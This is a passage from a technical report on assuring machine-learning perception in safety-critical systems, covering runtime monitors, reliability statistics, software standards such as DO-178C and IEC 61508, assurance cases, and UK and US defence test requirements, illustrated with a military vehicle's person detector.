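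Without SafeML, the network gave the same probabilities for a misread sign as for a correctly read one, 42% for "fully safe" and 4% for critical failure, as long as the vehicle's speed was within the limit that the classifier reported. When SafeML marked the image as unreliable, the probability of critical failure rose to 54%, even though speed and distance looked normal. Critical failure was the most likely state in all eight marked cases in the results.

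In two of those eight cases, the classifier had read the sign correctly. Whether the resulting fallback is non-disruptive, as Arshadizadeh and colleagues call it, depends on how often it happens. They tested mainly misread signs, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The rate could be high, because almost any single image has a narrower range of colours than a training category of thousands, which is the difference they point out in one misread image. The text also describes one unmarked sign as misread, while the table lists it as correct, so it is unclear whether SafeML missed any errors. The 54% is not a measured failure rate, because it depends on the conditional probabilities in the network. The design is still a sensible way to connect a monitor to a response, provided that someone measures false alarms and missed errors first.

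### Performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, count successes and failures separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. They start with a weak prior for each combination and update it as results arrive. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. They then weight each combination by how often it occurs, as in the earlier weighted sums. The component can run in "shadow mode", making predictions without controlling the vehicle, but someone must still find out which predictions were right.

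They applied the method to an object detector on 10,000 road images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show the problem in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a reason to restrict use or collect more data. With only 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 45%, but even its upper end is far below 65%. That seems reason enough to restrict use at once, although the 22 people may come from only a few images, in which case the interval would be too narrow.

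Herd and colleagues also report that combining the situations gives about 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the results, and they consider the pooled figure overconfident. The ratio may mostly reflect the number of situations, since each one starts with its own allowance for ignorance. The breakdown by situation is more useful than the ratio.

The method never discounts old results, so a detector with thousands of early successes could get worse for a long time before its estimated reliability fell much. It also covers only the situations on the list, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new condition. An army that records weather and time of day but not clothing would not notice that soldiers in a new camouflage pattern had become hard to detect.

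### Evidence for an updated model

When a monitor shows that performance has fallen, the developers may retrain the model. They then need to know which parts of the old evidence still apply.

| Change | Evidence that carries over | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detection threshold | Target, operational profile, stored scores from earlier tests | Misses and false stops, on encounters that played no part in choosing the threshold |
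| Retrained model | Hazard analysis, target, operational profile, labelled encounters kept out of training | Failure probability, robustness, recovery, and normal values for the monitors |
| New camera | Hazard analysis, target, frequency of each situation | The same tests as for a retrained model, with images from the new camera |
| New region | Results for situations that look the same there | Operational profile and every new situation |

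Retraining a detector can also undermine evidence about parts that haven't changed. The emergency brake may work in 99.5% of the encounters where the old model missed a person, but the new model will miss different people, perhaps more of them below the laser beam. So the team has to test the brake on the new model's misses as well.

The old version's failure bound can still reduce the testing a new version needs. Anyone the new version misses was either also missed by the old version or is a new loss, meaning someone the old version found. The new miss rate is therefore at most the old miss rate plus the rate of new losses. Suppose the old test showed, with 97.5% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 4 people in 1,000. The team then replays about 3,700 recent encounters in which the old version found the person, and the new version finds every one of them. The rate of new losses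 is then below 1 in 1,000, also with 97.5% confidence, so the new version misses fewer than 5 people in 1,000 with at least 95% confidence.

A direct test would take only 598 clean encounters, but someone would have to search the recordings for people the detector missed. The replay uses only people the old version found, so staff only have to confirm that each detection was a real person. The same method can also use hospital records that cover only referred patients. If the old classifier misses fewer than 5 cases in 100, and the new one refers every one of 122 confirmed cases that the old one referred, the new one stays within the limit of 8 in 100. This works only if the old bound still holds under current conditions and the developers haven't trained the new version on the replayed cases. The allowances also add up, so the detector's next update would need a new statistical test.

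Developers and authorities can agree on much of this before deployment, in a change plan that lists the changes developers may make, the tests each change must pass, and the data reserved for those tests. The US Food and Drug Administration has rules for such plans. With a plan in place, developers could retrain the screening classifier for a new scanner without reopening the argument about the target or the hazards. Using it for a second disease would fall outside the plan and need a full assessment. The plan should also divide the permitted chance of a lucky pass among the expected updates.

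*High Time for Pathology AI* adds that each update should be approved by a named person, recorded in an audit trail and reversible. Restoring the previous version helps only if its claim still holds. If the hospital retrained the classifier because a new scanner had made the previous version unreliable, restoring that version would bring the problem back, and doctors would have to read every scan until a new version passed its tests.

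## How conventional software is assured, and what carries over

Safety engineers were naming approvers, keeping audit trails and restoring old versions of software long before vehicles carried classifiers. Their standards mostly require evidence of how a team built and checked a program, and seldom require measurements of how often it fails. The vehicle with the person detector also runs a lot of conventional software, including its emergency brake controller. The army will therefore receive both development records and measured failure rates, and has to decide how to combine them.

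### Rigour graded by consequence

The team first works out the worst harm a software failure could cause, because this determines how much work the standard requires. DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011, covers software in aircraft and has five levels. EUROCAE, which publishes the European equivalent, still teaches DO-178C as the standard for airborne software in its course *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* (2026).

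| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None required |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None required |

An objective might be to show that the code complies with the design. Moving from level D to level C more than doubles the number of objectives. Moving from level B to level A adds only two, but someone other than the author must check twelve more objectives than at level B.

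IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes, the highest of which covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) and tables showing how strongly it recommends each technique at each level. In Defence Standard 00-55 of 1997, the UK Ministry of Defence prescribed particular methods, including mathematical specification of the most critical software. Later versions of 00-55 and its companion 00-56 leave more of the choice to the contractor, who must argue in a safety case that the result is safe enough.

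### Requirements, code and tests

Suppose the brake controller has this requirement: "Apply the brake if the scanner reports an obstacle and the vehicle is moving, or if the operator presses the stop button." Engineers number the requirement and link it to a part of the design, some lines of code and a set of tests. They follow the links forwards to check whether anyone forgot a requirement, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers must examine abnormal conditions, such as invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

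The team derives tests from the requirements, then measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line. Decision coverage also requires them to make the brake decision both true and false. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the team to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Four tests are enough to show this for the brake.

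| Test | Obstacle | Moving | Button pressed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | On |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests instead of 1,024.

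If the tests don't run some of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. But full coverage doesn't prove that the controller is safe, because all four tests would pass even if the brake were too weak to stop the vehicle on wet ground.

Configuration control keeps this evidence matched to the right product. The team records the exact version of every requirement, source file, compiler and test. When someone proposes a change, the team does an impact analysis, tracing the links between requirements, code and tests to find which checks to repeat.

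### Integrity levels and failure rates

None of this work produces a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce results that justified enough confidence. It also warns engineers not to treat a software level as a failure rate, so a safety engineer can't use "level A" to supply the number that a fault tree calculation needs.

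Under IEC 62304, a developer assigning software to a safety class must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. This prevents anyone from using an optimistic guess to argue for a lower class. A safeguard outside the software, such as a doctor reading every scan, can still lower the class. But a classifier that misses 4 cases in 100 gets the same class as one that misses 40, so the hospital needs a measured miss rate elsewhere in its risk analysis.

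IEC 61508 does contain numbers. The band for each SIL depends on how often the safety function has to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if they come more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

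The choice of column can determine whether a limit falls within a SIL band. A vehicle that meets ten people an hour belongs in the right-hand column, where the detector's looser limit of 5 misses in 1,000 encounters becomes 0.05 misses per hour. That is 5,000 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1, although the same limit would fit SIL 2 in the other column. Even the army's limit for the whole vehicle falls outside the bands. A mission with 20 encounters takes two hours, so one strike in 10,000 missions is 5 × 10⁻⁵ strikes per hour, five times the SIL 1 maximum.

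Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets its band by combining the known failure rates of its parts, but they cannot do this for new software. Instead, they follow the techniques recommended for the target SIL and claim a matching *systematic capability*, a measure of confidence that they have avoided design errors. A SIL 3 brake controller may therefore have a calculated failure rate for its hardware but not for its software.

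There is a long-standing dispute over whether SIL 3 techniques produce software that fails one-tenth as often as software produced with SIL 2 techniques. Direct evidence is hard to get, because demonstrating the weakest SIL 4 rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million failure-free hours. The levels are easier to defend as a way to direct effort, since it makes sense to check dangerous software more thoroughly even if nobody knows how many failures each extra check prevents.

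The published version of IEC 61508 Part 3, which covers software, belongs to the standard's second edition, from 2010 (IEC, 2010). Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The revised Part 1 clarifies the difference between the SIL a system needs and the systematic capability a team has achieved. It also introduces requirements on how independent the people who carry out assurance must be.

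Conventional certification rarely uses measured failure rates. However, IEC 61508 includes probabilistic testing among its techniques, and Dong and colleagues describe testing against an operational profile as established practice for conventional systems. Britain's nuclear regulator expects independent checks on reactor protection software as well as evidence of good development. These checks can include statistical testing, which suits reactor protection systems because they act only on rare demands that testers can simulate one after another.

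### The two approaches row by row

| Question | Process-based assurance | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | Behaviour that departs from a written requirement | A wrong answer on a demand, judged against the truth |
| What evidence does the team gather? | Requirements, reviews, links, tests and coverage reports | Labelled demands sampled from the operational profile, and a count of failures |
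| What does the team claim? | It met the objectives for the level | The failure probability is below a bound, with stated confidence and conditions |
| What does a change invalidate? | Checks on the changed code and on anything the impact analysis connects to it | The whole bound after retraining, or after a change in use that the test did not cover |
| What can an assessor check? | Any link from a requirement to code and a test | The sampling, labels, pass rule and arithmetic, and a repeat test on new cases |

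The first row shows a weakness of process evidence. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. The software was following its requirements, so it could have kept passing tests against them indefinitely. Counting dangerous outcomes over realistic flights, including some with a failed sensor, could have revealed the problem.

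A change in use can undermine either kind of evidence. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket built up horizontal speed faster, so a value in the software became too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch. The code had not changed, so a change-control process that required retesting only after edits would not have triggered a retest.

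However, process evidence has an advantage after a small repair. If an engineer corrects the stop-button code in the brake controller, they can follow the links from that code to the tests that involve it. They have no such links to follow after retraining the detector.

### What carries over to a trained model

ISO/IEC TR 5469 assesses how far each technique in IEC 61508-3 suits AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report separates the model from the ordinary software that runs it. Engineers can review the libraries that multiply numbers and apply coding standards to them, as with any other code, but TR 5469 considers coding standards very difficult to apply to the model.

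| Practice | What happens with a trained model |
|---|---|
| Tracing requirements | Hard for a goal such as "detect all pedestrians", because nobody can list every kind of pedestrian |
| Limiting module size | Engineers limit parameters, layers or connections, not lines of code |
| Formal proof | Possible to some extent, but hardly for the whole system |
| Probabilistic testing | Applies, if the team defines a target probability and a suitable test set |
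| Configuration control | Applies |
| Independent monitors | Apply, but engineers should consider differences in training data as well as in software |
| Analysing the impact of changes | Applies, and the team should plan for foreseeable changes during development |

For many other techniques, TR 5469 records only that they apply "as well". This makes it useful as a checklist, but not as evidence that the techniques work on a trained model.

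The loss of traceability is more serious than the table shows. In ordinary software, engineers usually give each hazard its own safeguard and keep the safeguards from interfering with one another, so they can test each one separately. Developers of a trained model may add images of people in wheelchairs to address one hazard and, in doing so, make the model worse at detecting children. TR 5469 warns that such additions affect the existing safeguards and that nobody can test the effect of one group of training images separately.

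Engineers can still trace part of a person-detection requirement. Existing standards for protective sensors break the task into smaller functions, such as returning a measurement within a stated tolerance for a given number of pixels. The vehicle's engineers could specify and test the camera this way. But the classifier can fail to recognise a kneeling person even when the camera measures every pixel correctly.

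The process discipline of conventional software helps most in data preparation. In an example from TR 5469, two people independently label each road image and a third labels a random 10%. The quality of such checks directly affects the measured failure rate, so evidence about the process is part of the support for that rate.

### Coverage of code and of neurons

Structural coverage loses most of its value for a neural network. The program that runs the network mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can exercise every line. The classifier's learned behaviour depends on its parameters, and one image leaves nearly all of their possible effects untested.

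In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute for code coverage. A neuron is one of the network's small calculating units, and a test set covers it if at least one input raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. In their experiments, ten random inputs ran all of the code but covered no more than 34% of the neurons in any network, so neuron coverage at least distinguished small test sets from large ones.

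The toy network used earlier to explain formal verification shows why covering every neuron is not enough. Its two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and it reports a person if 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. The inputs (0.6, 0.4) activate the first neuron and (0.4, 0.6) activate the second, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage if the activation threshold is zero. The network reports a person both times. A team that stopped there would not have tested any input for which the network reports no person, such as (0.9, 0.1), where the score is −0.5.

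A finer measure might require combinations of active neurons, but these become unmanageable as quickly as a verifier's separate cases do. Many combinations may be impossible, and the possible ones may be unrelated to danger. An engineer can trace an unexercised branch in the brake controller to a requirement, but can't do the same for an inactive neuron because nobody wrote a requirement for it. TR 5469 similarly argues that testing in general works efficiently for ordinary software because the structure of the program roughly matches the structure of the problem, and that most learned models lack this match.

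Experiments have also undermined the assumption that more coverage makes a better test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) describes generating test images to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a test set biased towards certain answers. Other coverage measures may still help developers find unusual failures, but they can't replace a sample from the operational profile, because the army can't work out how many people the vehicle will miss from knowing that the tests covered 90% of neurons.

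### The dispute over false precision

Critics of numerical claims worry that a figure such as "below 0.5% with 95% confidence" looks more certain than it is. The 95% covers only chance variation in the sample, not mistakes in sampling, counting or labelling. Once the figure is on a summary slide, readers may forget this limitation.

Two examples give the objection good support. Counting 598 frames as independent encounters produced a bound of 0.5% when the evidence supported only about 7.5%. In the robustness study by Dong and colleagues, the upper bound was given to four significant figures but was barely a quarter of the classifier's test error. In both cases, the assumptions added far more uncertainty than the calculation included.

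Supporters of measurement reply that a safety calculation still needs a software failure rate when engineers leave it out, and that stating one would at least let someone challenge it. The army's fault tree allows the brake to fail once in 1,000 demands. If engineers calculate that figure from hardware alone, they assume that the controller's software never fails. If the software also fails once in 1,000 demands, the brake's failure probability roughly doubles, and the detector's limit falls from 5 misses in 1,000 encounters to 2.5.

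This reply is convincing for modest targets. About 3,000 simulated or staged demands without a failure would support the 1 in 1,000 figure for the complete brake, whether its failures came from hardware or software. The test would cost far less than a serious accident. The reply is much weaker for a SIL 4 target, because no practical test can show that the brake meets it. Engineers then have to rely on careful development, simple designs and independent safeguards, even though nobody can calculate how much each contributes.

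Process evidence is less informative about a trained model than about conventional software. Reviewing the brake controller's code can reveal what it will do, but the detector's development records reveal far less about its behaviour. A measured rate with acknowledged weaknesses is therefore more useful for the detector than no rate at all. The sensible response to false precision is to publish the assumptions with the number and investigate those that could change the decision.

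### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An *assurance case* makes these assumptions explicit. It is a structured argument that breaks a top claim, such as acceptable safety, into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree. Dong and colleagues use a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence, in which each step includes the reason the evidence supports the claim. In their assurance case, the classifier's measured failure probability supports a higher-level claim about the whole system, and much of the argument concerns whether the assessor carried out each step of the measurement properly.

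For the supply vehicle, the top claim might be that it strikes a person in at most 1 mission in 10,000. Part of the argument could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tested detector is the one in the vehicle | Configuration records and a start-up check | A workshop may fit a different lens |
| It misses fewer than 5 people in 1,000 | 598 clean encounters drawn from the operational profile | Labellers may overlook people in long grass |
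| The brake fails at most once in 1,000 demands, even after a miss | Code reviews, coverage reports and staged tests on the detector's misses | Staged misses may not resemble real ones |
| The vehicle doesn't drive itself in fog | Visibility sensor and handover to a driver | The driver may take over too late |

Process evidence supports the first claim, and measurement supports the second. The third and fourth claims concern architectural safeguards, which need both kinds of evidence. If any row fails, the top claim is no longer supported, however good the other rows are.

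A *defeater* is a recorded doubt that would break the argument if it were true. The team gives each defeater an owner, then resolves it with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. For example, if labellers may have missed people in long grass, a second labeller could search a sample of recordings for them. If that isn't possible, the claim could exclude tracks with long grass. When a doubt remains, the person who accepts the vehicle should see it next to the claim it affects.

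A small doubt can have a large numerical effect. Suppose the assessor believes that the argument for the detector's limit is sound with probability 1 − x. If it is sound, the detector misses at most a fraction y of people, and if not, it misses at most a fraction w. The chance that it misses the next person is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x\,w.$$

With x = 0.05, y = 0.005 and w = 0.1, the result is 0.00975, nearly twice the permitted 0.005. If the assessor can't rule out a detector that misses everyone, w = 1 and the result is about 0.055. More encounters drawn from the same flawed sample would not reduce x, so the army would gain more from investigating the flaw or adding a safeguard that limits w.

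A team can write an assurance case to justify a decision it has already made. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise based on the assumption that the aircraft was already safe. The contractor had left many hazards open or unclassified. Recording a doubt therefore achieves little unless an independent assessor has the authority to delay acceptance until someone deals with it.

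The case also needs updating as the system changes. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring the key quantities behind the reliability estimate. Each alert from this monitoring could mark the claims it affects as unsupported until someone reviews them.

### Standards for learned components in 2026

Standards bodies are still adapting these methods to machine learning. TR 5469 has been available since 2024, but only as guidance, so a developer can't claim compliance with it as they can with IEC 61508. It sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods for Class III were known at publication. TR 5469 places a car's camera-based perception network in Class II, which suggests that the person detector would belong there too. But it leaves the developer to work out which extra evidence is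 sufficient.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The first contains requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project listing, says developers should use them with the existing functional-safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect an AI system. The vehicle uses both arrangements. The third part gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. For the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC describes only a clarification of AI in the standard's scope and references to outside guidance, so that edition will leave much of the subject to documents like these.

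Aviation is developing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still describes the document as a draft and now lists a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting examples and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the European aviation regulator is moving towards separate requirements for each domain.

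The 2025 draft of the aviation standard covers only models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze. It requires a conventional hazard analysis and adds a process for controlling data and training. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and an accepted level of error. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its performance thresholds, not that every answer is right. Aviation software files would then include measured performance, which DO-178C never required.

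The draft also excludes components above level C, which covers failures with major effects. A person detector for an uncrewed aircraft would probably need a higher level if one miss could kill someone. Existing aviation guidelines allow a component to have a lower level when an independent component, developed to a higher level, protects against the same accident, so designers may be able to lower the detector's level by adding such a safeguard. They would still need evidence that the detector and safeguard don't fail together, as the army does for its detector and brake.

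## Defence: what test authorities ask for and what trials can show

Armed forces largely approve their own equipment, so the supply vehicle and its person detector must satisfy a defence ministry as well as any civil standard the ministry adopts. In the UK, the main rules for AI are in the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). The US has a manual for operational testing, in which an independent team tests a system under realistic conditions, and two guidebooks for testing during development. None of these documents sets a failure rate that every system must meet.

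### What the UK ministry requires

Under JSP 936, a project must define performance targets for the conditions in which it will use the AI. It must then show that the AI meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. The risk owner, the person who accepts the risk, must judge whether the evidence is adequate.

Suppose the vehicle's limit is 5 misses in 1,000 encounters. Showing that it meets this limit takes 322 encounters without a miss at 80% confidence, 598 at 95% and 919 at 99%. If the limit is halved, the test at 95% confidence takes 1,197. A risk owner who asks only for "high confidence" has therefore left out the limit on misses, which can affect the number of encounters more than the confidence level does.

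Where AI replaces an existing method, the project must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the ministry allows the team to use the GALE rule and show that the new system is at least as good as the old method. If human drivers and the detector each handle 60 encounters without a miss, either could still miss nearly 5% of people, so their matching scores don't show that they are equivalent. Even if the army knew that its drivers miss 2 people in 1,000, the detector would need about 1,500 encounters without a miss to show that it is no worse.

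The team must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to inputs outside its intended design, as far as the team can reasonably expect them. For the vehicle, the team could drive it into artificial fog and check that it hands over to a driver. The ministry asks teams to think carefully about whether a failing system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". Stopping is usually safe on a training area, but stopping under fire may get the vehicle's escort killed.

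The ministry defines resilience as the ability to manage and recover from failure, but sets no measure or target for it. The vehicle's team could set its own, such as requiring the vehicle to slow to walking pace within two seconds of losing the camera image and return to normal within ten minutes.

A separate team must verify the model on data that the developers didn't use for training or testing. The ministry also wants data to be "balanced", which may mean including rare cases more often than they occur in real life. This helps training, but the team then has to reweight the miss rate to match the operational profile.

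A vehicle designed for civilian use needs further tests. The team must identify how military conditions differ from those the vehicle was designed for and find out where performance drops. If the assurance process leaves too much uncertainty, the ministry forbids the project from adopting AI.

The rules are demanding, and the UK Ministry of Defence admits that many of the supporting tools are unfinished. It calls the directive an "aiming point" and lets projects that fall short plan how they will comply. It promises to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. In a report on its progress in 2025, the ministry still called Part 1 its principal policy framework for AI.

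Part 2 is meant to give practical guidance, but its ethical risk toolkit was not open to the public, according to the Centre for Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*. Suppliers can learn more from the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the ministry's Defence AI Centre published. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that the handbook includes templates for "model cards", which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which do the same for the system around it. The handbook treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat as risks change.

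### What US testers have to do

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separates four sets of data. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to tune it. They share the third with the testers, so that both can check the finished model in the same way. Only the testers have the fourth, so developers cannot adjust the model to suit it.

This independent set has to represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example. Testers should report results for the two groups separately, because the overall miss rate depends on their proportions. Suppose the detector finds everyone in 500 familiar scenes and misses 6 people in 100 unfamiliar ones. Its miss rate on the whole set is 1%. If unfamiliar scenes make up 2% of real encounters, the estimated miss rate in use is 0.12%, but if an enemy raises that share to half, it is 3%.

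Test plans must include accuracy, precision and recall. For the vehicle, recall is the share of people the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that involve a real person. Testers also define measures suited to the mission, and check how quickly the system responds and how often it takes actions nobody requested. They test the model inside the complete system because developers may have to compress it to fit the vehicle's computer, and the compressed version can produce different outputs.

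The department also wants tests to show whether operators can predict what the system will do and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. An ordinary trial gives little evidence about this, since a good detector rarely fails. The testers could instead suppress the detector's output without warning and see whether the driver brakes in time. To show with 95% confidence that the driver fails to react to at most 1 in 100 misses, they would need 299 such events with no failure by the driver. Drivers who know the test is about braking will probably do better than drivers on a dull supply run.

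Survivability tests must include deliberate attacks, such as corrupting the training data or altering inputs to fool the model. After fielding, the programme needs a monitoring plan, criteria for when to run new tests, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the person detector did. The department excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning because procedures for testing them were not mature enough.

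The two guidebooks are advice for government test teams. In the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense recommends involving testers from the start of development, while they can still change untestable requirements. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. According to the guidebook, responsibility for safety in these systems shifts from the user towards designers, developers and testers. Its recommended methods include assurance cases, attacks by a test team, and runtime assurance, in which a simpler monitor takes over if the autonomous controller is about to break a safety limit.

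### The rules after the changes of 2025 and 2026

The US defence department has since changed its priorities and senior staff, and President Trump gave it the additional name "Department of War" in September 2025. The manual remained in place until at least July 2026, when the department's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it with no recorded change. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* includes the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, although the department replaced its process for setting military requirements in January 2026 and amended its acquisition framework in April.

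Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive sets up the review panel that checks test plans before formal development, so any programme that depends on the panel should check which version applies.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the office that wrote the manual cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The manual still requires independent testers to build secret datasets, examine models and follow systems after fielding, which takes specialists.

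### Sixty encounters on a range

Suppose the army has a test range for ten days and can stage six encounters a day with dummies and volunteers behind barriers. The detector finds all 60 people. The zero-failure rule then gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the miss rate at 95% confidence, almost ten times the limit of 0.5%.

A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has a 94% chance of missing no one in 60 encounters. One that misses 1 in 50 still has a 30% chance, so the trial does little to distinguish an excellent detector from a dangerous one. Even the 4.9% figure is valid only if the encounters are independent and typical of real journeys, which is doubtful if they all take place on one range in one fortnight.

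More encounters would help, but each one requires a range, a vehicle and a crew. The enemy can also raise the failure rate by changing tactics, as with the half-hidden soldiers, even if the detector stays the same.

Secrecy can also make test results hard to check. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data is at least as highly classified as the data, so outside researchers may be unable to repeat a test. The army could publish "no misses in 60 encounters", but that number means little without the test conditions, and publishing those might show an enemy where to hide. Testers also keep data secret from the developers. If the detector misses someone and the testers share the image so the developers can fix the fault, that image can no longer serve as an independent test.

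Suppliers also keep some information secret, so the US manual tells testers to help write contracts that give them access to the model, its training data and the training method. In the UK, contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, but this is good practice rather than an obligation. The ministry still requires the same confidence in purchased AI as in its own, and warns that its teams may have to make up for missing evidence.

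How much access the team needs depends on the test. To count misses, the team only has to run the detector on its own encounters and be sure that the supplier doesn't change the detector afterwards. Formal proofs require the model's parameters, and the strongest attack searches usually do too. Without the training data, the team can't easily check whether the model was trained on its test images.

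Frequent updates can leave every version poorly tested. Suppose the supplier delivers ten monthly versions and each one gets through 60 encounters without a miss. The 600 encounters support an upper bound of 0.5% on the *average* miss rate of the ten versions. The version now in the vehicle could still miss 4.9% of people if the other nine missed nobody. To apply the older results to the current version, the team has to compare the versions directly, for example by replaying recorded encounters.

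### Designing the trial

A team with only 60 encounters can do better than picking them at random. Suppose four factors might affect the detector, each with three settings. There are 81 possible combinations, but the nine in this table include every pair of settings for any two factors.

| Light | Posture | Background | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Standing | Track | Pale |
| Bright | Kneeling | Grass | Dark |
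| Bright | Lying | Trees | Camouflage |
| Overcast | Standing | Grass | Camouflage |
| Overcast | Kneeling | Trees | Pale |
| Overcast | Lying | Track | Dark |
| Dusk | Standing | Trees | Dark |
| Dusk | Kneeling | Track | Camouflage |
| Dusk | Lying | Grass | Pale |

The team can run each combination six times, which uses 54 encounters. Suppose people lying down at dusk account for 1 real encounter in 100, and the detector misses half of them. The designed trial has a 98% chance of revealing at least one of these misses. Sixty encounters drawn at random from the operational profile have a 26% chance, and more often than not they would include nobody lying down at dusk.

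The plan can still miss a problem that occurs only when three particular settings combine. For instance, none of the planned encounters has a person lying down at dusk in camouflage, so the team might use some of the six spare encounters to test that. The Department of Defense also warns that learned models can fail abruptly between tested points, so a table with no failures doesn't guarantee that the model will work in the conditions between them.

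A designed trial is a good way to find the detector's weaknesses, but the simple failure bound doesn't apply to it because the trial doesn't follow the operational profile.

### Validating the simulator

Simulation can supply the missing encounters at little cost, and the US manual recommends it for rare and dangerous conditions. Before using the results, the department has to verify the simulator (check that it works as designed), validate it (check that it matches the real world closely enough for its purpose) and accredit it (officially accept it for that use). For AI, testers have to focus on how faithfully the simulator represents the system's performance and environment.

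The obvious way to validate it is to rebuild each real encounter in the simulator and compare the outcomes. Let d be the probability that the simulated detector finds a person whom the real one misses. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

If all 60 pairs agree, the team can show only that d is below 4.9%. Even a perfect simulated record would then support no tighter bound than the real encounters alone. Showing that d is below 0.5% takes about 600 matched encounters, and the team could have used those to test the detector directly.

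Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed only if the team compares more than hits and misses. It could, for example, compare the distance at which the detector first finds the person. Suppose the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, and in the 60 real encounters the average distance is 40 metres with a standard deviation of 7.5. If distances follow a bell curve, only about 3 in 100,000 fall below 10 metres, which would meet even the army's stricter limit. But 60 encounters can't show that the bell curve holds that far from the average. A few people in long grass, whom the detector finds at 5 metres, would invalidate the calculation.

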